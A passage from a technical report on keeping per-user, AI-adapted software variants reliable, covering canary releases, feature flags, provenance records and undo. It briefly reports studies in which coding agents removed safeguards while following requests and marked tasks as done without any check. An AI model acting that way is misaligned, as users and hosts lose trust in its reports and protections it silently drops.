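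Roy ran the loop for seven weeks on two products, a framework for trading strategies on blockchains and a platform for signals. The loop produced 1,094 accepted changes in more than 285 iterations, and the regression check found no regressions. Pass rates on the quality checks started between 76 and 91 percent and rose to 100 percent.

These numbers show that such a loop can run for weeks and produce a great deal of work. They are weaker evidence that nothing broke, because Roy designed the loop, chose the check and reported the result. The count would miss any regression that the check didn't cover. Even if the check caught everything, zero regressions in 285 independent iterations would be compatible with a true rate of about one per hundred. If it caught only half, the rate could be about two per hundred. Roy also ran no comparison product without the check, so the report can't show how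 many regressions the check prevented.

The loop was partly a response to He and colleagues' findings, but Roy's headline results don't include complexity or duplication. We therefore can't tell from them whether the code decayed while its behavior held up.

Roy's trading framework also has an advantage over many applications, because the loop can carry out a transaction on a copy of a blockchain and check whether the balance changed correctly. The calendar's host could similarly send reminders to a test mailbox and check that they arrive. If the scenarios had included a weekly patient, this would have revealed the fault in March. But a full scenario for the trading framework took 80 to 230 minutes, including repairs, and Roy maintained two products rather than thousands of variants.

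### From tangled code to wrong behavior

SlopCodeBench and the Cursor study both found that code becomes more complex when agents do much of the writing, though they used different measures and people remained in charge of the Cursor projects. The security experiments show that an agent can remove a safeguard while doing exactly what the user asked. None of this establishes that a more complex program is more likely to go wrong at the next request.

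Individual failures, such as those from duplicated records in EvoWeb, show how it can happen. Shukla and colleagues also found more flaws in versions that had become more complex, even after controlling for the editing round and the kind of request. But a new feature can add both code branches and flaws without the branches causing the flaws.

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no general correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018 on a scale from −1 to 1). Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost. Erosion might matter more after fifty adaptations than after five, but the benchmark has at most eight checkpoints, so it can't test that.

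*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) distinguishes messy code from broken code more directly. Agents did 1,996 later tasks twice, once starting from code that agents had previously modified and once from the developers' own version. The share of tasks that ended with all accumulated tests passing was 14.0 percentage points lower when they started from the agents' code.

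In 68 percent of the tasks, however, the agents' code was already failing tests for earlier work. Only 1.9 percent of those tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7 percent when agents started from the developers' code. These tasks account for the entire overall loss, since the agents' code was no worse a starting point than the developers' when it still passed all the earlier tests. But the agents may also have written their cleanest code in those cases, so the result doesn't prove that poor structure is harmless.

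A direct test would give agents the same long series of requests on two versions of a program that behave identically, one tangled and one tidy. Until someone runs that test, a host has more reason, on current evidence, to repair failing behavior before the next adaptation than to reorganize working code. Safeguards need separate protection because an edit may remove them without causing any test to fail.

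## Feature flags and canary releases in production

Some faults pass every test that a host runs before release. Companies with large online services therefore use feature flags and canary releases to give a change to a few people first, compare them with everyone else, and withdraw the change if something goes wrong. Companies have used both methods for more than a decade, but the methods depend on many people running the same code, which is no longer the case when every user has a different variant.

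### How a feature flag works

A feature flag is a condition in the source code. If the flag is on for the current user, the program runs the new code; otherwise, it runs the old code. The flag's setting is stored outside the program, so the host can change it without releasing a new version.

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (acolyer, 2015) quotes a 2015 paper in which Facebook's engineers described their flag system, Gatekeeper. Each flag has a targeting rule made up of conditions on attributes such as the user's country, phone type, number of friends or employment at Facebook. If a user meets the conditions, Gatekeeper applies a sampling rate, such as 1 or 10 percent. In 2014, engineers created or updated tens of thousands of these rules, and the website checked them billions of times a second.

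Programs usually decide who sees a new feature by calculating a number from the user's account number and the flag's name. The results look random, but the same input always gives the same number, so the feature doesn't appear and disappear between visits as it would with a new random draw each time. Suppose each user gets a number from 0 to 99, and one user gets 7 for a new month view in the calendar. At 1 percent exposure, only users with the number 0 see the new view. At 10 percent, users numbered 0 to 9 see it, including this user, who keeps it as exposure rises to 100 percent. Because the calculation includes the flag's name, different users get each new feature first.

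Keeping each user in the same group also makes the comparison between versions more reliable. Sysdesign-wiki's *Sticky canary session affinity* explains that if Netflix viewers alternated between correct and faulty data, nobody could tell whether the faulty data had made them stop watching. According to a Facebook manager's talk, transcribed in Harrison's *The Billion Versions of Facebook You've Never Seen* (2018), Facebook also divides the users in an experiment into about 10,000 segments so that engineers can try a revised feature on people who never saw the earlier attempt.

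A typical Gatekeeper launch begins with the engineers building the feature. It then moves to 1, 10 and 100 percent of employees, to perhaps 5 percent of the users in one region, and finally to 1, 10 and 100 percent of users worldwide.

If a problem appears at any stage, the engineers turn the flag off. Without a flag, they would have to wait for another rollout, which is a reason Instagram gives for not writing such conditions directly into the code. At Facebook, a changed setting went through about ten minutes of automatic tests and then took about 15 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers. Turning off a flag works less well on phones, where a bad experiment can linger because some people run versions of the app that are years old.

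### How a canary release reaches a verdict

In a canary release, engineers expose a change gradually, measure its effects, and decide whether to continue the rollout. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and the evaluation of that deployment.

The host begins by choosing what to measure. Google recommends ranking possible metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would perceive, and keeping at most about a dozen. For a simple web service, the share of failed requests and the response time are better choices than processor use, which can rise without harming anybody. The physiotherapist's lost reminders would not have shown up in any of these metrics, because an unsent reminder causes neither a failed request nor a slow response. To detect the loss, the calendar's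 host would have to compare the number of reminders sent with the number of appointments due.

The host then decides how many users receive the change and for how long. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20 percent of requests. If it handles 5 percent of the traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point. This protects most users but makes the fault harder to see in the overall figures, so the host must measure users with and without the change separately. The canary must also run long enough to receive a representative mix of requests, preferably at a busy time, when performance problems tend to appear. Google advises against replacing the whole system and comparing the days before and after, because weekdays differ from weekends even when the software hasn't changed.

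Google and Netflix built Kayenta, an open-source tool, to automate the comparison. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe how the host sends a small share of traffic, such as 1 percent, to the new version. The host also starts a fresh copy of the current version, because a program that has just started may behave differently from one that has run for weeks. Kayenta's documentation calls this copy the "baseline", although it is the current version, not a fixed early one.

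Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains how Kayenta's standard judge scores a canary release. For each metric, the judge runs a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements without assuming they follow a bell curve. The metric fails only if a 98 percent confidence interval for the difference lies outside a tolerance band and the change exceeds a size the host has set. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores.

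Suppose the calendar's host weights a group of four error metrics at 60 percent and a group of two speed metrics at 40 percent. If one error metric fails, the groups score 75 and 100, and the total is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, a passing score of 95 and a failing score below 75. A score of 85 lies in between, so the host can have a person decide. The host can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero.

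A canary compares the new version with the current one, so small losses can accumulate over many releases, as they did under Feng and colleagues' Reset policy. Absolute targets would limit this decline. Google recommends them for a different reason. The two versions may share databases and other equipment, so a faulty new version can also harm users of the old one, and the comparison may hide the problem. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes another weakness in Google's internal system, which uses past results to decide which differences are normal. If engineers keep retrying a release that fails, the system eventually accepts the dangerous behavior.

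### What canaries catch and miss

Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's canary analysis service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day and had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups that did not use it had noticeably more such outages, but they may have differed in other ways, and nobody can observe how bad a prevented outage would have been. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

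Kaul and Phillips don't report how many faults Kayenta caught or missed. *The Data Canary* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) notes that Netflix also published no error rates for a canary that checks its catalog data.

*Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, Continuous Delivery 2.0's summary of the Facebook paper, describes two cases. In one, a canary stopped a rollout after detecting that logs were overflowing. In the other, an engineer overrode a canary's rejection, and the change caused crashes. Over three months, 16 percent of high-impact incidents involved configuration, despite code review, automatic tests and canaries. Facebook's canary took about ten minutes, and muratbuffalo (2016), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, asks whether that is long enough to reveal slow faults such as memory leaks. It would be too short to test whether a reminder due the next day works.

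False alarms limit how many checks a host can add. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account from Meta, illustrates this with hypothetical rates. A safe change passes all three initial canaries 86 percent of the time. With three more, it passes all six only 23 percent of the time, mostly because one of the new canaries is very unreliable. Without that one, the rate rises to 76 percent.

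Meta finds unreliable canaries by repeatedly running each one on a change to a setting that no program reads. The change cannot break anything, so every failure is a false alarm. Skipping the canaries that fail too often cut the average failure rate of individual runs to less than a third. Meta has since observed one large problem that a skipped canary might have caught. A calendar's host could test its own checks the same way, by repeatedly submitting an adaptation that changes nothing and counting how often they reject it.

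### Flags that nobody removes

Once a feature has reached everybody, or the host has abandoned it, its flag has no purpose. Until somebody removes the flag, both branches stay in the code, and programmers have to keep both in mind. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) traced the flags in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, and GitLab, a software development platform.

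| | Kubernetes (8.5 years) | GitLab (5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags remaining in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |

Some of these additions and removals only rearranged the list, which inflates both counts, but the number of remaining flags has clearly grown. The physiotherapist's ten requests also took about half a year. If each request had its own flag and the host removed flags at GitLab's pace, most of the flags would still be in the code when the tenth request arrived.

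Companies know they should remove old feature flags, but they postpone the work. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) reports that Slack's developers have to set a removal date when they create a flag and get an alert if they miss it. A practitioner elsewhere complained that the clean-up is "always next week". Leaving old flags in the code can be dangerous. One trading firm reused an old flag and set off a large number of unintended trades.

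Coding agents may make it cheaper to remove old flags. The delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 a month. In *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chandratre and Datar (2026) counted 1,659 outdated flags, each of which would take an engineer one to two hours to remove. Their agents produced usable removals for 45 of 50 flags, 31 of them without correction, at an average of $4.79 and 14 minutes per flag.

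An agent removing a feature flag cannot tell from the code alone which branch to keep, because the default in the code may differ from the live setting. DoorDash's agents look up the live setting, and an engineer confirms it before the agents edit anything. Chandratre and Datar observed no regressions in the 50 removals, although this result is compatible with a true regression rate of up to about 6 percent.

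### Staged release of AI-written code

Some companies now regard canaries as protection against faults in AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens, which provides kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80 percent of its service releases and over 95 percent of its critical-path releases. They had not seen code quality fall, which they credited to careful human inspection, but they expected to need lighter safeguards as models wrote more of the code.

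*WhatsCode* (2025), an account of AI coding at WhatsApp, reports that some AI-written code passed basic checks but contained faulty logic that appeared only under particular conditions. This supports testing in production, because a canary release can expose such a fault if those conditions arise among its first users. *WhatsCode* recommends broad tests, provenance records and gradual rollback.

In a survey cited by the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), 93 percent of organizations had a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56 percent said they always enforced it. None of these sources compares AI-written changes released with and without a canary, so the case for using canaries is based on experience with ordinary code.

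### One user per variant

Suppose 1 percent of a user's actions in the calendar fail, and an adaptation raises this to 2 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of actions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the change (the test's power). With rates of 1 and 2 percent, n is about 2,300.

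A host whose 100,000 users each perform 50 actions a day could give the change to 1 percent of them and collect 2,300 actions in a little over an hour. The physiotherapist alone would need 46 days with the new version, plus 46 days of records from the old one. The physiotherapist makes a request about every 18 days, so two more adaptations would arrive before the test ended.

| Failure rate before and after | Actions needed in each group | Days for one user |
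|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 46 |
| 1% and 5% | 280 | 6 |
| 1% and 20% | About 40 | 1 |

One user's data can therefore be enough to detect a gross failure, but the user would often notice it anyway. The comparison is also less reliable than these figures alone would indicate, because there is no control group. Other users have different programs and habits, and comparing the physiotherapist's use in March with February mixes the effect of the adaptation with that of a trip with the team.

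An automatic judge's score may not show how little evidence supports it. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23 percent, more than the host allows, but still passes because the measurements vary too much. Spinnaker also recommends treating missing data as zero for error counts, so if neither version has recorded an error, their records are identical and the metric passes. A variant could get a perfect score because its user had not yet opened a broken invoice page. A host should therefore require a minimum number of uses before it accepts a pass.

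### Substitutes for a large group of users

Companies already use methods similar to all the substitutes below, but on programs that many people share. The value of these substitutes for single-user variants has so far been inferred rather than tested.

| Substitute | Existing practice | Untested for single-user variants |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded sessions | Artificial test traffic | Whether old recordings fit a changed program |
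| Run both versions side by side | Copied live traffic at Facebook | Whether two copies of a user's data stay comparable |
| Pool similar changes | Google's use of past verdicts; a risk model at Prime Video | Whether results carry over to differently written code |
| Offer a recurring change in stages | Ordinary flags and canaries | Whether enough users want the same change |
| Canary the model, prompt or envelope | Model updates through Facebook's configuration system | Whether early results predict faults that appear months later |

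To replay sessions, the host records a user's actions, starts the old and new versions from the same stored data, and repeats the actions in both. This removes differences between people and between weeks, and it is fast. As calculated earlier, identical results on 766 random cases can rule out a loss of one percentage point, and the physiotherapist produces that many actions in 15 days. The assurance is weaker here because one person's successive actions aren't independent random cases. Still, a replayed week from February would have exposed the lost reminders in March.

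Someone has to separate mistakes from the differences the user wanted. Recorded clicks may point to buttons that have moved. Google warns that test traffic in a billing system could charge real customers, so the host needs stand-ins for payments and e-mail. Stand-ins can hide faults, as the simulated audio player did in Mailspring.

The host can run both versions side by side on live actions instead of recordings. The user sees one version, while a hidden copy of the other receives the same input and the host discards its output. In the talk Harrison transcribed, Facebook's manager said engineers did this for new versions of News Feed and Search, at considerable cost. Duplicating one person's calendar would cost far less. But once the physiotherapist enters an appointment that repeats every ten working days, which the old version cannot store, the two copies of the data begin to diverge.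 The method therefore suits the first few days after a change, and functions that the change should not affect.

Pooling users who ask for the same change provides more data. If 46 users asked for appointments colored by patient, they would together produce 2,300 actions in one day. Google's canary service similarly groups past releases by program, location and other features to learn from them. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a model trained at Amazon's Prime Video to predict which code changes were risky. The model detected an average of 83 percent of risky changes across two datasets, and code complexity predicted risk better than the number of lines changed.

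However, an agent may write those 46 adaptations in 46 different ways. If one fails on 20 percent of actions and the others fail on 1 percent, the average failure rate is only 1.4 percent. Pooled results can show a host whether its agent usually handles a kind of request well, but not whether a particular user's version works. A host could use them to decide which requests need closer checks.

When many users want the same thing, the host can turn one good adaptation into a shared feature, review its code and release it in stages. Fahim and Ferrari's proposed second stage, in which developers inspect a function before others receive it, would fit this process. People who ask for a feature may differ from those who don't, so the host should choose at random who gets it first and compare them with those still waiting. This restores an ordinary canary release, but only for popular requests,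 so it doesn't help with the ten-day repeat if only one physiotherapist needs it.

Canary releases are better suited to testing the system that produces adaptations than to testing the adaptations themselves. The host can give some users a new model, prompt or adaptation envelope and count how often they undo the changes it produces. Detecting a rise in the undo rate from 10 to 15 percent takes about 680 adaptations in each of the canary and control groups. If users make requests as often as the physiotherapist, a host with 1,000 users split evenly between the groups would need about 25 days. A host with 100,000 users could put 5 percent of them in the canary group and finish in under three days.

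*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that update themselves. The host sets the criteria beforehand and chooses the size and length of the canary according to the risk. If the host wants to check the results repeatedly, it needs a test that allows for this, like the betting test described earlier. There is little research on this use of canaries, and *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) finds little formal work on canaries for machine-learning models whose data keep changing.

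Undo counts also miss faults that users haven't noticed. Invoices with the wrong date might not affect the counts until weeks after the canary has passed. If the host withdraws a bad prompt, the adaptations the prompt produced remain in users' variants until somebody finds and repairs them.

### Apple's rule on code that changes after review

Feature flags can give nearly every user a different version of an application. Facebook's manager said that hardly any two people see the same Facebook. Each version combines branches that programmers have already written and reviewed. Ten on/off flags have just 20 branches, and thousands of people may run each one, although unusual combinations can still fail. An adaptation, however, adds code that did not exist when programmers reviewed the application, and perhaps only one person will ever run it.

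Apple's App Review Guideline 2.5.2 bars iPhone apps from downloading, installing or running code that would change what they or other apps do, according to The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates*. Such a rule prohibits a newly downloaded adaptation but not a flag that selects between two branches already in the reviewed app. TBPN Digest's *Apple blocks vibe-coding apps from App Store* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to assure customers that an app won't change after Apple has approved it.

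In March 2026, Apple was blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode, which let people create software by describing it. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reports that Apple cited its long-standing rules. A spokesperson denied that the policy specifically targeted such apps. In *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, mjtsai asked why Apple was stopping only the updates if the apps had been breaking an old rule all along.

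The dispute was partly about where the generated software ran. Particle.news' *Apple Halts App Store Updates for AI 'Vibe Coding' Apps* reports that Apple's reviewers objected to previews inside the apps and told developers to open generated software in an external browser or stop generating software for Apple devices. Replit and Vibecode had agreed to changes, and their updates were reportedly close to approval. Apple removed a third app, which *Apple Blocks Vibe Coding Apps on the App Store* identifies as Anything. Its makers had moved the generated code into a web view, a browser window embedded in the app, but TBPN Digest reports that Apple rejected this change.

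These companies' apps mainly generate other programs. A calendar that downloads new code to change itself would violate the rule more directly. Better testing would not help, because the rule makes no exception for code that works. The calendar's host could submit every adaptation for review, but Apple would have to examine every change any user asked for. The host could also offer the adaptable calendar on the web and limit the iPhone app to features Apple has reviewed, with flags to choose among them.

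## Logs, undo and upstream releases

Tests and canary releases will miss some faults, so a host must also be able to find out later what went wrong in a variant and undo the change. Suppose the physiotherapist notices in mid-April that weekly patients have had no reminders for a month. The host's support staff open a program that nobody else runs. They can see from the code that the reminder job looks for separate entries and that repeating appointments no longer have any, but they can't tell which request caused this, whether the agent did it on purpose, or what else it changed at the same time.

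### What a provenance record has to contain

Software suppliers already publish signed statements about how they built a program. Many use in-toto, a framework in which each statement names a product, gives its digest and lists claims about it. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it changes whenever the file does. SLSA, a specification for supply-chain security, defines the claims for a software build and separates the inputs by who controls them. For the calendar, the user's request would be an external parameter, which the host must check before trusting. The model and prompt versions would be internal parameters, the starting code and libraries would be dependencies, and the agent's session log would be a byproduct.

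These fields are meant to let other people rebuild the same product from the same inputs. But the same request may not produce the same code again, so the host also has to keep the generated code.

The log also needs to record how the agent understood the request. Users often settle the details over several messages and then type "go ahead", so the final message alone doesn't show what they asked for. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each line of generated code to both the final instruction and the planning messages before it. When a later change rewrites the line, the earlier conversation stays available. In a survey, 21 of 24 people rated the clarity of this way of representing intent at least four out of six, although they had seen only screenshots.

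An agent's statement that it has finished doesn't show that its work was checked. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) analyzed 45 working sessions from one developer's computer. Agents marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing code, 186 of them (58 percent) with no check in between. Of the 3,548 edits that agents requested, 40 never succeeded, so a host should record an activation only after the program confirms it.

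Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a signed in-toto record that covers much of this, including the task, the tools, the accountable person, the model requested, and the model used. They describe a design and report no results from its use. They point out that a valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true or complete. The agent must therefore have no access to the signing key or the stored logs.

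For the physiotherapist's sixth request, a full record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Adaptation | Number 6 in the physiotherapist's variant |
| Request | March 9, 10:02: "Let me repeat an appointment every ten working days" |
| Interpretation | Working days are Monday to Friday, including public holidays. All repeating appointments become rules. The agent asked no questions. |
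| Starting point | Variant after adaptation 5, based on the January release, with the digest of each |
| Agent | Exact versions of the model requested and the model used; host's prompt, version 14; adaptation envelope, version 3 |
| Code difference | One commit: 6 files, 212 lines added, 87 removed |
| Earlier adaptations it uses | Number 3 (check for overlapping appointments) |
| Stored data | Format 1 to format 2: 9 rules replace 342 separate entries. Snapshot at 10:09. |
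| Check results | Host's tests: 812 of 812 passed. New tests: 14 of 14 passed on the second attempt. Tests for adaptations 1 to 5: the host did not run them. |
| Activation | March 9, 10:11, after the program confirmed the switch |
| User's later choice | March 9: kept. April 13: reported missing reminders for weekly patients. |

Support staff can look up when a patient with weekly appointments last received a reminder and find the adaptation that became active just afterwards. In its record, they can see that the adaptation removed repeating appointments from the list of entries and that nobody reran the reminder tests. They can also see that the calendar will schedule treatments on public holidays, a mistake that hasn't caused trouble yet.

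The user makes this choice after the host signs the record at activation, so the host can add the choice in a second signed statement that refers to the record by its digest.

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard from the maker of the Cursor code editor, records which lines of code came from which conversation and model. It does not specify how to store the records or what to do with them after a merge. This is a serious gap for variants because every upstream release can move the lines that the records refer to.

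### The privacy cost of keeping requests

A request such as "Color Mrs. Brandt's appointments red until her hip has healed" contains medical information. Session logs can contain even more private information. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. About half of these records were messages in which the agents repeated those strings.

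Khan and K S built a log that stores events but no text. It took up a fifth of the space of the original logs, but it couldn't show what a user had asked for. The calendar's host could reasonably compromise by keeping the request and its interpretation, which are short, and deleting the full session after a few weeks. EU rules will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Kainan and Hershman note that these rules don't automatically cover a tool used to develop other software.

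Users may later ask the host to delete a request. In Git, each saved version has an identifier that depends on all the versions before it, so removing one version changes the identifier of every version built on it, as SLSA's *Source* requirements explain. The host should therefore store personal text outside the code history and put only a digest in the signed record. After a deletion, the record would still show which model handled the request and which checks ran. Someone could guess a short request by comparing its digest with those of likely sentences, so the host should add a random value to the text before calculating the digest and delete that value along with the text.

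Some of the people who saw Tracybot warned that companies could misuse its records to monitor developers. A company that hosts a physiotherapist's calendar could likewise learn a lot about how the physiotherapist works. If the calendar runs on the user's own computer, the full records can stay there until the user asks for help.

### Code, stored data and the outside world

Undoing the invoice feature from request 8 would involve three tasks. The host can restore the code in seconds by switching back to a saved version, as SELF does with its Git checkpoints, but the calendar's database would still contain the invoices. Patients would also have received them by e-mail, and some would have paid.

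*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full copy of the earlier state exists, whoever restores it has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Code in a private variant usually meets all three. Stored data often meets them only for a while, because the user keeps working with it. A sent invoice fails the third condition immediately.

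### When old code meets new data

Suppose the host responds to the missing reminders by restoring the code from before March 9. That code can read only separate entries, so all the weekly appointments disappear from the screen. The host could also restore the data snapshot from March 9, but at thirty appointments a week, the physiotherapist would lose about 150 appointments added since then.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with four small text files. In each file, an agent edited one paragraph and then someone else edited another. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later edit in all four cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one each time. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. In a similar database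 test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked as it had at the start, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the lost row.

The host can avoid most of this by changing the data format in stages, a method that programmers call "expand and contract":

1. The calendar adds rules for repeating appointments but keeps the separate entries. It writes every change in both formats, and all existing code continues to read the entries.
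2. The calendar converts the older repeating appointments into rules and checks that both formats produce the same dates.
3. New code starts reading the rules. The calendar continues to write entries for the coming year, including those for the ten-day pattern.
4. Once no code reads the entries, the host deletes them.

Until the last stage, the host can restore the old code without losing an appointment. February's reminder job would also have kept working, because it would still have found an entry for every weekly patient. The host could have discovered that job before deleting the entries by logging which code was reading them. The disadvantage is that somebody has to finish the change. The agent starts a new session for each request, so the provenance record should list any remaining stages.

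Snapshots are still useful when a conversion fails immediately. In *RippleCP* (2026), saving a coding agent's files and conversation took 4.4 seconds on average, restoring them took 9.7 seconds, and a compressed copy took up about 14 megabytes. Such a copy doesn't include running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that a program left running after its files are restored may still hold the newer contents in memory, so the host should restart the calendar after restoring it. An intact snapshot can also contain the fault. Every copy of the calendar from late March is complete, but a calendar restored from one would send no reminders to weekly patients.

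### Compensating for what has already happened

A host can't recall an e-mail, but it can send a correction. Database researchers developed this idea in 1987 as the "saga", which divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order.

| Step in billing a treatment | Compensating action |
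|---|---|
| Record what the patient owes | Add an entry that cancels the debt |
| Issue a numbered invoice | Issue a credit note for that number |
| E-mail the invoice | E-mail an explanation with the credit note |
| Receive payment | Refund the payment |

Experiments with AI agents suggest that ordinary code should control this process. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to book flights for three people and made the third booking fail, so the agents had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. A rival system that plans its compensation in advance succeeded once. RAC, which logs every action and works backward through the log, succeeded twice. But with a stronger language model, no system succeeded in any of its three attempts. These are very few runs, but they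 give no reason to expect a better model to solve the problem by itself.

RAC also treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find another action to compensate for it. A host should assume that such an action does have side effects, much as Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown actions as irreversible. Even people who study reversibility disagree about particular cases. When one of these two researchers checked 148 ratings in their draft catalog with AI assistance, 75 matched exactly, and most of the others moved to a class of actions that are harder to undo.

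Another danger is that an agent repeats an action that has already been carried out. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or changing a database's format. Each task was run normally and then with a fault, in which the outside service carried out the action but its confirmation got lost. The agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of the normal runs. When they had succeeded normally, they succeeded with the fault only 46.7 percent of the time. Commercial models showed the same kind of gap.

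Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3 percent of trials. An idempotency key, an identifier that a program attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognize a repeat, can prevent this. The keys prevented every duplicate in the three tasks where the service supported them. Across all tasks, the rate fell only to 45.4 percent, because most services ignored the keys. The calendar's host should therefore check whether its e-mail and payment services recognize repeats before it lets an agent send credit notes.

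Holding back outside effects for a while is safer still. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy and keeps messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. The system stopped forbidden effects before they left it in all 45 test tasks, compared with 14 for checks based on existing defenses. In five rollback scenarios, the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume correctly. The median rollback took about four milliseconds, but rollback can't reverse a message that has left the outbox. If the calendar held new invoices until the evening, the physiotherapist would have the rest of the day to notice a mistake.

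These experiments cover actions an agent takes during a task. An adaptation keeps running for months after the agent has finished, so the host needs to label each stored record and outgoing message with the version of the variant that produced it. The host could then find and correct exactly the invoices that June's time-zone change left with wrong dates.

### Removing the third of ten adaptations

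In July the physiotherapist finds the overlap warning from request 3 more annoying than helpful and asks the agent to remove it. Two later adaptations depend on its code. Request 6 uses the overlap check to find free dates for a series of appointments, and request 10 edited the same check to account for time zones.

The agent first has to find these connections. Git shows that adaptation 10 changed lines written for adaptation 3, but the agent has to search for the function's name to find that adaptation 6 calls the overlap check. Neither method would reveal a connection through stored data, like the one between the reminders and the list of entries. So the agent also removes the warning in a sandbox and reruns the tests for all the other adaptations.

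The agent then asks what the physiotherapist wants removed, and whether the calendar should still avoid occupied dates when it creates a series. The physiotherapist says it should. The agent therefore removes only the code that displays the warning and keeps the overlap check with its time-zone correction. It doesn't reverse the whole February commit, because that would cause a conflict where request 10 edited the code and would delete a function that request 6 needs. The host's records now list the check under adaptation 6, so if the physiotherapist later gives up the ten-day repeat, the agent will know that it can remove the check too.

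If the physiotherapist had answered no, the agent would also have removed the check and the time-zone correction inside it. That correction exists only because the calendar has both an overlap check and local times. Research on software product lines, families of programs built from a shared set of features, has long dealt with such code. In 2009, Kästner and colleagues described the difficulty as the "optional feature problem", in which two features may each make sense alone but their code is hard to separate. Ten adaptations form 45 pairs, and any pair can have code of this kind.

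Tests that expect a warning are now obsolete and must also go, including any that request 10 added for warnings across time zones. The physiotherapist or the host should approve which tests to delete, and the remaining tests must pass. The host then activates the removal of the warning as adaptation 11, with its own record, and keeps the history of adaptation 3. No data or messages need correcting, because the warning only appeared on the screen.

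DoorDash's agents follow a similar routine to remove old feature flags. Chandratre and Datar describe how an agent finds the flag's definition and every use of it, edits the code and updates the tests, which must then run at least 95 percent of the changed lines. An adaptation may not mark where its code begins and ends as a flag does, so the host should at least save each adaptation as a separate commit. *Atomizer* (2026) gives an example from a real project in which one commit fixed a compiler warning and corrected an unrelated function name, so reverting it to undo one change would also undo the other.

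### Rollback, removal or regeneration

The physiotherapist could also get rid of the warning by returning to the version before request 3 or having an agent rebuild the variant from the other nine requests.

| | Full rollback | Selective removal | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptations left | 2 | 9 | 9, with new code |
| Stored data | Needs converting back; the old program has no place for debts or invoices | Unchanged in this case | Needs converting to the new code's formats |
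| Main danger | Loss of features the user wants | An overlooked dependency | New mistakes in features that worked |
| Best use | Soon after a bad change | One unwanted feature | A variant too tangled to edit safely |

Many undo systems for agents work like a full rollback. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a stack of past actions. If the calendar's adaptations were on such a stack, the host would have to reverse the last seven before reaching the third. A full rollback is still the best emergency measure, since it needs no analysis and works well while few later changes depend on the bad one.

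Regeneration could produce a cleaner program, perhaps with one date calculation instead of three. But if each replayed request had a 5 percent chance of going wrong, all nine would succeed only about 63 percent of the time (0.95^9). At SELF's median of seven minutes per request, replaying them would take about an hour. The agent should receive the recorded interpretations and the user's later corrections along with the original requests, or it may repeat old misunderstandings, such as the one about public holidays. The results from FeatureLoop also suggest giving the agent the requests one at a time.

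### Taking in an upstream release

The host's May release contains the security fix for invitations and a new way of storing repeating appointments. The agent can start combining it with the variant by running a three-way merge of the January release, the May release and the physiotherapist's code. The invitation fix merges cleanly because no adaptation has changed that code. The storage code conflicts because the host and the physiotherapist's agent have both rewritten it.

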